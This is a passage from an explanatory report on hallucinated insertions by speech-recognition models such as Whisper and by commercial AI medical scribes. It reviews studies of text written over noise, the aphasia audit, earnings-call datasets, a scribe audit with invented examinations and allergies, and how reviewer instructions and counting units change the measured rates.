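| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that three of the 20 heads account for more than 75% of the hallucinations. However, the decoder has 32 layers with 20 heads each, and "head 1" means the first head in every layer, so the three heads are 96 out of 640. Heads with the same number in different layers have no special connection, and a few of the 96 might account for most of these hallucinations.

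The heads' effects don't add up, so attributing a percentage of the hallucinations to each head is also misleading. Disabling heads 1 and 11 together left more hallucinations than disabling head 1 alone, and disabling head 0 along with the three left more than disabling the three alone. These heads also help the model transcribe ordinary speech, since disabling all three raised the word error rate by about two thirds.

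Wang and colleagues report that disabling any of 12 other heads increased the hallucination rate, which they interpret as a sign that these heads help with noise. But the rate started at 99.97%, so it could rise by only 0.03 percentage points, or about three clips. An increase that small is very little evidence for their interpretation.

Most of these clips had produced just the word "so", and only 8.5% of the hallucinations were longer than five tokens. The masking results don't separate short outputs from long ones, so they show that the three groups of heads help to start text over noise, but not that these heads produce invented sentences.

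*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) reports a stronger test, on models that answer questions about images. The researchers disabled the heads they suspected and, for comparison, repeatedly disabled the same number of heads at random. Disabling the suspected heads lowered the hallucination rate, while disabling random heads left it almost unchanged. A similar comparison in Whisper would show whether heads 1, 6 and 11 are special or whether disabling any three heads makes the decoder write less.

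Looping seems to have a different source. Glazer and colleagues collected 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself, then replaced the activity of one decoder component at a time with activity from a normal recording. Replacing the cross-attention activity in layer 23 alone stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Replacing the activity of self-attention or feed-forward modules had no measurable effect. Cross-attention connects the decoder to the audio, so a loop may begin when the decoder stops tracking its position in the recording. This could help explain why Barański and colleagues got mostly loops after adding noise and mostly stock phrases after adding silence.

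These results don't show that the decoder alone causes text over noise. Aparin and colleagues greatly reduced such text by altering only the encoder's features. A successful repair is also weak evidence of where a fault began. When Zolkepli retrained small parts of Whisper, changing feed-forward modules as well as attention worked better than changing attention alone. In his three smallest set-ups with both empty clips and spoken stock phrases, models retrained in both places wrote words for 70% to 76% of voice-free clips, compared with 80% to 91% when he changed only attention. Changing both also nearly doubled the number of adjustable parameters, which may fully explain the difference.

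## Studies of transcripts made from real speech

Recordings of interviews, meetings and phone calls are mostly speech, so researchers must compare each transcript with what people said to find insertions. This takes far more work than counting the words a model transcribes from silence.

### A count from 2023

Koenecke and colleagues carried out the first large outside check of Whisper. They used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke, that makes it harder to express oneself in speech. The 437 speakers talked about their lives, retold fairy tales and described pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of this audio into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them to OpenAI's Whisper service twice, in April and May 2023.

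Inserted text usually changed from one run to the next, as in the peanut-butter clip, so instead of checking every transcript by ear, the researchers used a program to pick out segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human version. Manual review then confirmed insertions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because this method misses any insertion that came out the same both times. However, the 1.4% includes segments where only one of the two runs went wrong. The 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with insertions, or 1.2% of all transcripts, which is closer to the rate someone would have seen by transcribing each recording once.

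Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the 312 transcripts as harmful, based on the kind of text Whisper added, not on measured damage to anyone. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, invented names, relationships or health conditions in 13%, and signs of false authority, such as web addresses or a YouTuber's sign-off, in 8%. These categories are broad. One speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he "killed a number of people". Another transcript was classed as harmful because Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" after a sentence about Cinderella.

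### Pauses and aphasia

Koenecke and colleagues found that Whisper inserted text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia (92 of 5,335) and 1.2% of segments from the control group (95 of 7,805). The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), and it remained when they compared speakers of similar age, gender, race and education (1.8% and 1.1%).

Pauses were one suspected cause of the insertions. Voice activity detection found no speech in 41% of the average segment from a speaker with aphasia, compared with 15% for the control group. Segments with insertions were 29% non-speech on average, compared with 26% for segments without them.

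That last comparison is weaker than it looks because it mixes the two groups. Speakers with aphasia account for about half of the segments with insertions but only 40% of the rest, which alone would raise the average. Within each group the difference is small: 42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group.

Koenecke and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of an insertion while the others stay the same. The last column below shows their coefficients converted into percentages.

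| Factor | Coefficient (standard error) | Change in the odds of an insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Non-speech share of 41% instead of 15% | 0.951 (0.438) for a change from 0% to 100% | +28% |
| Ten more spoken words | 0.056 (0.011) per word | +75% |
| Speaker has aphasia | 0.368 (0.204) | +44% |

The effects of pauses and word count are statistically significant at the 5% level, while the effect of aphasia itself is significant only at the 10% level. These results don't show that pauses explain the gap between the groups. Speakers with aphasia pause more, which raises their odds by 28%, but they also say fewer words per segment (12 instead of 16), which lowers their odds by about 20%. These two effects nearly cancel out, leaving a difference of 44%, about the same as the raw gap, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

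Pauses seem to make insertions more likely, which fits the first prediction, but other features of aphasic speech, such as broken-off sentences, may also matter. Word count may have an effect only because longer segments have more places where a transcript can go wrong.

An overall figure like 1.4% does not show these differences between groups of speakers. In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues warn that standard audits often overlook such details and so risk masking harm to people with aphasia.

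### Was the problem specific to OpenAI?

When Koenecke and colleagues sent the 187 segments to Whisper again in December 2023, only 12 still produced insertions. Some improvement was likely due to chance, since a segment that fails once will not always fail again. But the totals imply that 125 of the 187 had failed in both earlier runs, so an unchanged Whisper would have failed again on most of them. Koenecke and colleagues attribute the improvement to an update in late November.

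It is less clear how far Whisper's overall insertion rate fell, because an update that repairs some segments can introduce insertions in others. A random sample of 250 segments contained one new insertion, but with a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

Koenecke and colleagues also tested two Google services (an older one and the newer Chirp) and services from Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI. None of the six produced a comparable insertion on the 187 segments, and they concluded that hallucination was then "an OpenAI-specific concern". Google's older service had transcribed all 13,140 segments, but they report its result only for the 187.

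However, these were the segments on which Whisper had failed, and models often fail on different clips. Zolkepli collected recordings that made Whisper large-v3 loop, and its close relative Whisper turbo looped on only 17.2% of them. If a rival also inserted text in 1.4% of segments, but in different ones, it would produce an average of 2.6 insertions in these 187 segments, and none about 7% of the time. A clean result for one service therefore proves little. Six clean results together, or 1,122 transcripts without an insertion, suggest that these services on average inserted less than Whisper did in such interviews, but they can't show that only OpenAI's model had the problem.

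HALAS is a dataset of annotated earnings calls, in which executives present their company's results and answer analysts' questions. Barański and colleagues ran four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on 57,390 segments and selected clips on which the transcripts disagreed most. Two paid annotators checked each clip by ear, and a third settled disagreements.

All seven models inserted content, in 21.4% to 43.8% of the 3,611 clips. Whisper large-v2 had the highest rate, although the paper's own count of 1,518 clips works out to 42.0%, not 43.8%. Nvidia's Canary and Canary Flash had rates of 33.6% and 30.4%, higher than the 23.8% of Whisper large-v3. This comparison is fairer than the one on the 187 segments, because Barański and colleagues selected clips for disagreement among all the models rather than for the failures of one.

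Koenecke and colleagues did not test Nvidia's models, so they may have been right that the six services they compared with Whisper did better. Their tests ended in January 2024, though, and are a poor guide to what those companies sell now.

HALAS also offers some support for the first prediction. Barański and colleagues divided the clips into two parts and, in the smaller part, kept only clips longer than a second with at least three words. The hallucination rate was 22.6% in that part and 33.6% in the other, which still included very short clips.

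### Words that suit the setting

A model's ten most common inserted phrases made up 55% of its insertions in HALAS on average, ranging from 34% for Canary Flash to 83% for Parakeet. Thirteen words and phrases appeared in the lists of all seven models. Most of them, such as "you", "okay", "thank you" and "yeah", would fit any conversation. "Question" and "ahead" fit earnings calls in particular, where the chair might introduce each analyst with "please go ahead with your question". "Mr" appeared in six of the seven lists. "Thanks for watching", which Barański and colleagues had often found over non-speech audio, was not among the thirteen.

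The models therefore seem to have inserted phrasing typical of earnings calls, though Barański and colleagues don't draw this inference themselves. "Question" and "ahead" are ordinary words that might turn up in any kind of talk, and no list from the same models on other speech is available for comparison.

It is also unclear how the models would have detected the setting, since many clips are too short to reveal a topic. In the larger part of the dataset, one clip in twenty lasts 0.26 seconds or less. Some clips may cut a phrase in two, so that a recogniser completes "go" with "ahead". The recogniser would still be filling a gap with an expected word, but that expectation would depend only on the phrase being common, not on anything specific to earnings calls.

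The models may also have learned from one another. Zolkepli points out that Nvidia trained later versions of Canary and Parakeet on a collection of transcripts written partly by Whisper. If the same is true of the versions in HALAS, it could explain why the lists overlap, though not why "question" is on them. A good test would be to run the seven models on casual phone calls. If "question" and "ahead" were no longer on the lists, the setting would be the most likely explanation.

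Longer insertions give clearer examples of text that follows the context. In the umbrella story, Whisper then invented a scene in which the character "closes the umbrella". After a description of Cinderella's ball gown, it added that viewers were waiting for the full version the next week, mixing the fairy tale with the language of broadcasting. In an Associated Press report, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), another speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they "were Black". But after a sentence about a ball landing in a father's lap, Whisper recommended the website of the US disaster agency. So the second prediction holds for both stock phrases and text that fits the context, but hand-picked examples can't show which is more common.

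In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) recorded ten adults aged 65 or over talking in Dutch to a prototype health chatbot. One answered "gaat wel" ("it's okay"), and Whisper large-v2 wrote the Dutch for "thank you cordially for watching and until next time". Anyone reading that would notice the mistake. In another case, somebody said that something was "again too complicated", and Whisper turbo wrote the Dutch for "yes, it is very good". This mistake is harder to notice because it fits a conversation about well-being, but it gives the opposite impression of how the person is doing. The sample was 199 segments, about 11 minutes of speech, and van Dijk and colleagues chose their examples from the worst transcripts, so the study does not show how often such errors occur.

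Stock phrases seem to dominate transcripts of recordings that contain hardly any speech. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of automated phone calls, used Whisper turbo to transcribe its recordings. In transcripts of US recordings that were less than a quarter speech, the most common word was "thank", followed by "beep". In the other US recordings, "call" and "press" were among the most common words. Some callers do say "thank you", but the researchers distrusted the transcripts of the near-empty recordings enough to exclude them from their analysis.

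Many of the short phrases in HALAS are harmless, but some change the meaning. Barański and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, rate how far each insertion changed the meaning. It rated more than a quarter of every speech model's insertions as severe, and more than 38% for Canary, Canary Flash and Whisper large-v2.

### Speech unlike an audiobook

HALAS covers only one kind of talk, but Atwany and colleagues tested 20 models on a wide range of collections, using up to 1,000 samples from each. GPT-4o mini judged whether each transcript contained a hallucination by comparing it with a reference text, without the audio. The table gives the percentage of samples with a hallucination for four of the models.

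| Speech | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper tiny | HuBERT-large (CTC) | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Earnings calls (SPGISpeech) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Mock medical consultations | 4.5% | 16.8% | 12.0% | 22.8% |
| Meetings | 10.1% | 26.3% | 29.5% | 14.9% |
| Supreme Court hearings | 15.4% | 31.6% | 20.4% | 37.1% |
| Air traffic control | 17.6% | 63.9% | 11.0% | 35.7% |

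In one legal recording, a speaker read out the reference "patel para thirty eight page three hundred and fifty five". Whisper medium transcribed it as "How much is the tail?" A recogniser can get little help from context with a string of names and numbers, and nothing in everyday English closely matches it.

Atwany and colleagues also measured how much each collection differed from LibriSpeech by comparing a neural network's internal features for the two. The further a collection was from LibriSpeech, the more the hallucination rate rose, with a correlation of 0.91. They attribute this to distance from the training data, but LibriSpeech is only a stand-in for that data. Whisper was trained on highly varied internet audio, which may well have included meetings and court hearings.

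The finding is that models hallucinate more on speech that is less like a clean audiobook. Such speech tends to be noisier, faster and full of interruptions, and also less familiar to the models. The correlation could therefore come from weak acoustic evidence, unfamiliar material or both.

The percentages also include more than inserted content. GPT-4o mini was instructed to count any large change of meaning as a hallucination, and an example in its instructions included a substitution, "amoxicillin" in place of "paracetamol". Counting substitutions probably explains why HuBERT, a CTC model that usually produces garbled words rather than invented sentences, did so badly on medical conversations and meetings. It also makes these figures a poor test of the third prediction, that models which rely more on text context insert more. The labels are also uncertain. Two people who judged the same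 transcripts agreed 71% of the time, and a person and GPT-4o mini agreed 60% of the time.

Speech language models show a similar contrast between formal and casual speech. In *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps*, Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral each hallucinated in 1.1% of English speeches from the European Parliament, but in 20.6% and 15.8% of utterances from phone conversations, respectively. An automatic rule labelled the hallucinations by combining word error rate with a score for changed meaning. On parliamentary speeches that people had checked by hand, this rule found only 44% of the hallucinations. On messy phone calls, it may instead count transcripts with many ordinary errors as hallucinations, so the real contrast is probably smaller than reported.

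### How often insertions occur in everyday use

None of these samples represents everyday use, and published rates vary widely even for a single model. All the figures below are for Whisper large-v3.

| Speech | How the researchers found insertions | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings calls, difficult clips only | Annotators listened to the audio (Barański and colleagues) | 23.8% |
| Earnings calls, same collection | A program looked for long loops and for words where nobody spoke (Zolkepli) | 0.39% |
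| Earnings calls, another collection | A language model compared texts (Atwany and colleagues) | 0.4% |
| Meetings | A program looked for long loops and for words where nobody spoke (Zolkepli) | 2.94% |
| Meetings | A language model compared texts (Atwany and colleagues) | 10.1% |

HALAS does set a minimum insertion rate for the collection its clips came from. The annotators found insertions by Whisper large-v3 in 858 clips, so the rate across all 57,390 segments is at least 1.5%, even if the clips they didn't hear had none. For Parakeet the minimum is 2.1%. Zolkepli's program found only about a quarter as many for Whisper, because it can't detect an invented phrase in the middle of real speech. His rate of 0.05% for parliamentary speeches is probably too low for the same reason.

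A strict definition of hallucination can bring the measured rate close to zero. Xie, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, tested seven recent models, including one they had built at the carmaker NIO. They counted a hallucination only if a transcript was more than 50% longer than the correct text and had no word in common with it. Rates were between 0.007% and 0.014% on English test sets, and reached 1.8% for one model on speech that mixed Chinese and English. The peanut-butter recipe would not have counted, because its transcript shares the words "bread" and "butter" with the correct text.

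Users whom Burke and Schellmann interviewed reported far higher rates. A researcher found insertions in eight of every ten transcripts of public meetings that he inspected, and a developer found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These are personal accounts, not measurements, and Schellmann also worked on *Careless Whisper*.

Even so, they don't contradict a rate of about 1%, because the users counted whole transcripts and Koenecke and colleagues counted short segments. A half-hour recording contains 180 ten-second segments. If each had an independent 1.2% chance of an insertion, 89% of half-hour transcripts would contain at least one. If the chance were 0.05%, about 9% would.

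## Studies of summaries and audits of AI-written medical notes

Insertions are harder to define in a summary than in a transcript, because a transcript should repeat what people said and a summary has to reword it. If a patient mentions pain "after I eat", a summary can correctly call it "postprandial pain" even though nobody said "postprandial". Researchers who look for inserted content in summaries must therefore decide what the source supports, and their criteria differ enough to change the results severalfold.

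Researchers still use a distinction that Maynez and colleagues introduced in 2020 between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add information the source doesn't contain (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Literal Summarization*). Inserted content is closer to the extrinsic kind. Some extrinsic hallucinations are true. For example, a summary of a news story might correctly add a minister's first name that the model learned in training.

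Summaries can contain errors even when the source is written text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot through a tube in the artery. Four models had hallucination rates of 23% to 25%. Of the errors, 45% gave the wrong side of the body and 31% misnamed the reopened vessel. The researchers suspect that the models mixed up these terms because such reports repeat them often. Most of these errors seem to be substitutions, and a preference for common words can't explain why a model would write "left" for "right", since both are common. But one model also described a stretch of artery that the report never mentioned.

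### Three scribes and 142 consultations

An AI scribe listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs. The most detailed independent audit of these products is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C, and obtained 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, real British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 were simulated American consultations, and the researchers wrote the remaining 40.

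Scribes B and C received audio. Scribe A received a transcript, so any insertion in its notes must come from the writing stage. It wrote two notes per consultation, in different formats. None of the products had access to a patient record.

Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, searched each note twelve times for possible errors. Eleven searches each looked for one known type of error, and the twelfth looked for any other error. The model proposed 13,678 candidates and rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately compared each remaining candidate with the full transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all the notes.

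One author, a doctor, checked 21 of these findings and upheld 20. An independent clinician checked 12 others and upheld them all. The same mistake often turned up in several searches, so Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

| Kind of failure | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 207 | 33.5% | The patient recalls a blood-sugar result of about 7.7%, and the note gives 7.0% |
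| Addition | 181 | 29.3% | The note reports disturbed sleep, which nobody mentioned |
| Omission | 143 | 23.1% | The patient answers a question about allergies, and the note leaves the answer out |
| Irrelevant or misplaced text | 46 | 7.4% | Text appears under the wrong heading |
| Unclassified | 41 | 6.6% | |

The 31.3% covers every kind of failure, so the share of notes with inserted content is presumably lower. The number of additions isn't an exact count of inserted content either, because some of that content is classed as wrong output. For example, one patient said that the pain had started "yesterday", and Scribe C's note gave the date as August 9, 2026. Nobody in the consultation mentioned August, but Fox and colleagues class such dates as wrong output because the patient did mention a time.

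### The examination that never happened

In ten of the consultations, the transcript shows that no physical examination took place, yet at least one scribe described examination findings. In one telephone call, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but can't. Scribe C's note still has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash.

The patient described the rash over the telephone, but the AI scribe recorded it as something the clinician had observed, which added a false claim that an examination had happened. A later reader would probably give an observed rash more weight than a described one, and would have no reason to suspect that nobody had looked at it.

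Scribes B and C made this kind of error, but Scribe A did not. Fox and colleagues count 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors. They don't know how many of the other consultations were remote, so these figures don't show how often a scribe invents an examination when there was none.

The most likely explanation is that the scribes were filling in a template, as in the earlier example of the "Allergies" heading. The text under an examination heading usually describes what a doctor found, so a scribe with only the patient's own description to draw on would write it up as a finding.

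This is an inference from the notes, because the companies don't reveal how their products work. Fox and colleagues did not test it by adding or removing headings. Scribe A's detailed and short formats offer a rough comparison. The detailed notes averaged 0.447 verified findings each and the short ones 0.461. If extra headings alone caused many errors, we would expect more findings in the detailed notes. But Scribe A made few of the insertions that a template might explain, so it is a poor product for testing the idea.

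### Filled templates and other errors

A scribe that fills a template from expectation should write typical entries in the places where finished notes usually have one. Fox and colleagues' examples are often in those places but are not typical entries. The last two columns of the table are a judgement based on their descriptions.

| Consultation | Note | Usual place for an entry? | Typical entry? |
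|---|---|---|---|
| No examination, by telephone | Examination findings | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody states the patient's sex | A female patient | Yes | Yes |
| Symptoms began "last December" | December 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| The patient's name is inaudible | "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand | Yes | No |
| The answer about allergies is inaudible | An allergy to aspirin | Yes | No |
| The patient measured 37°C at home | 13.7°C, among the clinical measurements | Yes | No |
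| The doctor suggests a thumb splint, then withdraws it | The splint "applied" | No | No |

Invented names and sexes formed the second-largest group, with 93 findings from 34 consultations. All three scribes made such errors. Several of Scribe A's notes described a patient as female from the first line, although nobody had stated the patient's sex and Scribe A had no voice to infer it from. Medical notes very often open with the patient's age and sex, so a model that starts with the usual sentence has to supply a sex.

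Expectation can explain why Scribe C supplied a name, but a model that simply chose a typical name would have written something like "John", not "Gemzar". The scribe may have matched an indistinct name in the audio to a word from a vocabulary full of drug names. That would be a recognition error, in which weak acoustic evidence combined with a general expectation of medical words. Without the scribe's intermediate transcript, nobody can tell whether this happened.

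Another of Scribe C's notes calls a patient who gives his name as John Smith "a 32-year-old woman". This error is harder to explain, because the name should have made "man" the expected word. Perhaps the scribe used the actor's voice, or perhaps it wrote the opening before taking the name into account, but both are guesses.

The most dangerous example is the aspirin allergy. A patient with chest pain was asked about allergies, and the answer was inaudible on the recording, but Scribe B wrote down a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so a false allergy could lead them to withhold it. A template would most obviously have produced the opposite error, since the most common entry under "Allergies" is presumably that there are none. The scribe may have inferred "aspirin" from the context, because the drug is relevant to chest pain. It may also have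 interpreted the unclear sound as a word.

Fox and colleagues did find errors closer to the expected kind. In one group of 20 findings, from eight consultations, the notes included advice that the doctor never gave and negative answers to questions that nobody asked. In one case, the doctor asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded advice about those risks as part of the current consultation.

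The recorded temperature of 13.7°C contains two errors. The patient took the reading at home, but the note lists it under clinical measurements, as a template would encourage. The number is far too low to be an expected value, so confusion between "thirty-seven" and "thirteen seven" is a more natural explanation.

In the splint case, expectation seems to have played little part. The doctor said "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm", but Scribe A recorded that a thumb spica, a type of splint, had been applied. Scribe B made a similar error. The words were in the conversation, but the scribes did not apply the correction.

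Misheard drug names also belong in a separate category. In one note, the skin cream Cetraben became the allergy tablet cetirizine. This looks like an ordinary substitution because the two names begin with similar sounds, but the note then contains a treatment that nobody prescribed.

The examples support the idea that scribes tend to fill gaps where a detail is expected, but they give weaker support to the prediction that the added detail will be typical. They also don't show how often scribes fill gaps, because Fox and colleagues did not count how many times a scribe left an unknown detail blank or marked it as unknown.

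Some of the gaps might not exist in a hospital or surgery, where a scribe can often take the patient's name and sex from the medical record. 27.3% of the notes still had a verified failure when invented identities were excluded, and 24.8% did when invented dates were excluded too. Invented identities or dates were the only failures in 37 of the 177 notes with a failure. A scribe connected to the record might have a rate above or below 24.8%, because the record might also prevent errors about medication and might fail to prevent some about dates. The record wouldn't show whether an examination had taken place.

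### How the reviewers' instructions change the rate

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the instructions to the reviewing models. They had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors. This time they told it to accept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable.

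| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with an accepted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model for disagreements | Reject if defensible | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Accept if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Given the same notes, transcripts and candidate errors, the same model accepted more than eight times as many candidates under the lenient instruction. Even when both models were given the same instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5.

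Some evidence suggests that the published 31.3% is too low. The two clinicians who checked the accepted findings also checked 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected. They didn't know which items had been rejected, and they judged all 13 to be real errors. However, between them they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, so they may have tended to agree with any error pointed out to them.

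Clinicians also disagree with one another. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians showed only fair agreement on whether reported errors in notes were genuine. In another study, by employees of a scribe company, unassisted clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the automated reviewer reported many that didn't matter.

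The choice of standard affects insertions and omissions differently. Fox and colleagues' models accepted 24.6% of candidate fabrications but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. A reviewer can check an invented fact by looking for it in the transcript, but for an omission must decide whether the note needed the fact. In 10 of 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined further, the fact was elsewhere in the note, though perhaps not where a doctor would look for it.

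The 29.3% and 23.1% are therefore not good evidence that scribes add more than they leave out. In the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare with theirs, human reviewers classed between 54% and 86% of errors as omissions. Taylor and colleagues (2026) counted notes instead of errors and found an accidental omission in 18% of notes. The corresponding figure for Fox and colleagues is 15.4%, so the two studies' omission rates are much closer than the shares of errors suggest.

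### When is an inference an insertion?

Vachhani and colleagues, who work for the medical documentation company Augnito, argue that many supposed hallucinations are good medical reasoning. They had a language model write notes in the common SOAP format for 100 anonymised consultations. The format's four sections are subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the doctor finds), assessment and plan. An AI judge then compared each claim in the notes with the transcript.

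The first version of the judge had to mark a claim as hallucinated unless someone had stated it directly. It gave an average hallucination rate of 35.2%, apparently the share of a note's claims marked as hallucinated. The second version could also accept paraphrases, equivalent drug names and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and it had access to medical reference data. The rate fell to 9.1%, compared with 10.4% from human annotators.

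(The word "strict" can cause confusion here. Vachhani and colleagues' strict judge was strict with the note and found more errors. Fox and colleagues' strict reviewers were strict with the accusation and found fewer.)

Some of the first judge's objections were plainly wrong. It rejected "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril, and "nausea without emesis" because he had said "vomiting". The case for allowing diagnoses is also reasonable. In the same consultation, a man describes burning stomach pain after six months of ibuprofen. The doctor orders a test for ulcer-causing bacteria and prescribes a drug to protect the stomach, but says "ulcer" only when explaining the test. Vachhani and colleagues consider "peptic ulcer disease" a valid entry in the assessment, and warn that penalising such entries could teach models to write notes that stay close to the transcript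 but leave out what the next doctor needs.

The example also shows the risk. The doctor suspected an ulcer and wanted tests, yet the note lists peptic ulcer disease as an assessment without marking it as suspected. The note also recommends considering a referral to a specialist, which the doctor never mentioned. The second judge accepted this because guidelines advise it. A doctor who signs the note then appears to have made a recommendation that came from the software. According to Fox and colleagues, Australia's medical regulator treats a scribe as a medical device if it generates a diagnosis or recommendation the clinician did not state, but not if it only transcribes.

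Another accepted phrase was "alert, in no acute distress". Vachhani and colleagues justify it as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure. The transcript contains no vital signs, so the judge had no evidence that they were normal, although the doctor examined the patient in person and may well have noticed that he was alert.

Their sample note contains other unsupported details. It gives the patient's age as 54, which is not in the transcript, though the number may have come from a record. It also gives him a "15 pack-year" smoking history, where a pack-year means a pack of cigarettes a day for a year. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years but doesn't say how much, so the figure looks carefully calculated but is apparently based on an assumed pack a day.

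The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% doesn't show that the two judges flagged the same claims, because Vachhani and colleagues compare only the averages and the spread of scores. They say that both judges caught the genuine fabrications, but the two examples they give, a family history of bowel cancer and an allergy to sulfonamides, don't appear in the printed note.

A judge that accepts whatever a clinician might reasonably infer could miss the insertions that fit the context best, because those are also the most likely to seem reasonable. Vachhani and colleagues limit this risk by telling the judge to reject any medication, dose, procedure or test that nobody mentioned. That rule should catch an invented examination, but the allowance for standard phrases could let part of such an examination through.

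Separating claims about the patient's condition from claims about what happened in the consultation makes the dispute easier to settle. Symptoms and test orders can support a suspected diagnosis that nobody named, but medical reasoning cannot show that a doctor examined a rash, asked about allergies or gave advice, since those events either happened or didn't. The telephone examination is therefore inserted content under either side's definition. Fox and colleagues' reviewers also had explicit instructions to excuse justified clinical inference, so Vachhani and colleagues' objection does little to reduce the 31.3%.

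### Counting sentences and counting notes

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest rate comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), which reports 18 experiments with GPT-4. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, mostly from the collection of recordings with actors that Fox and colleagues used. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 sentences.

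Much of the gap between 1.47% and 31.3% comes from the difference in units. Notes in this study had about 29 sentences each, so 191 hallucinated sentences in 450 notes is 0.42 per note. Fox and colleagues' estimate of 265 distinct errors in 565 notes is 0.47 per note. These rates are far closer than the percentages, though they aren't directly comparable because the second includes omissions and depends on a much stricter review.

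The 1.47% is also an average over very different set-ups, so it doesn't describe any single system that a doctor might use. In one experiment, the model broke the transcript down into separate facts before writing the note. That experiment produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total from all 18 experiments. Another experiment started from a deliberately poor note. The 450 notes also appear to include 25 that clinicians wrote.

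Asgari and colleagues classed 43% of the hallucinations as fabrications, information with no basis in the transcript. Another 30% negated a relevant fact, 17% mixed up unrelated topics and 10% invented a cause for a condition. They judged that 44% of all hallucinations could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected, compared with 17% of omissions. Omissions were more common, with 1,712 transcript sentences missing from the notes.

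The plan section contained the largest share of major hallucinations. This section can include instructions for a colleague or patient, who may act directly on one that the model inserted.

### Do doctors insert less?

Doctors also make mistakes in their notes, so a hospital learns little from an AI scribe's error rate unless it knows its doctors' rate. Fox and colleagues had no doctor-written notes for comparison.

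Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from some of the same transcripts. These notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. The clinicians were working from a transcript and had not seen the patient, so the test doesn't reproduce a doctor writing from memory after an appointment. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which sells an AI scribe.

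Another company's study had the opposite result. Fox and colleagues report that Palm and colleagues (2025) compared AI-written and physician-written notes for the same consultations. Reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about each note, so the figures don't separate trivial additions from dangerous ones. Fox and colleagues take the 20% rate for physicians as a sign that the standard was demanding.

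Another possible reason for that 20% is that doctors can know things that are not in the recording, from the patient's file or from looking at the patient in silence. A reviewer who has only the recording could mistake these details for inventions when they appear in the note. A scribe without access to the record lacks this information, so a sentence that the recording doesn't support may be accurate in a doctor's note but a guess in a scribe's. A comparison that relies only on the recording could therefore make doctors look worse than they are.

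Comparisons of general quality don't settle the question either. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Reddy and colleagues (2026), in which thirty reviewers rated notes by eleven AI scribes and eighteen people without knowing who had written them. The human notes scored higher on every aspect of quality. But the study used a version of a rating scale on which reviewers in earlier research had barely agreed, and a quality score doesn't measure how many facts a writer invented.

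The evidence so far doesn't show whether AI scribes add more unsaid content to notes than doctors do. In a convincing test, doctors would see patients and write their own notes, AI scribes would write notes on the same consultations, and reviewers would have the patient's record as well as the recording.

### Letters written from complete information

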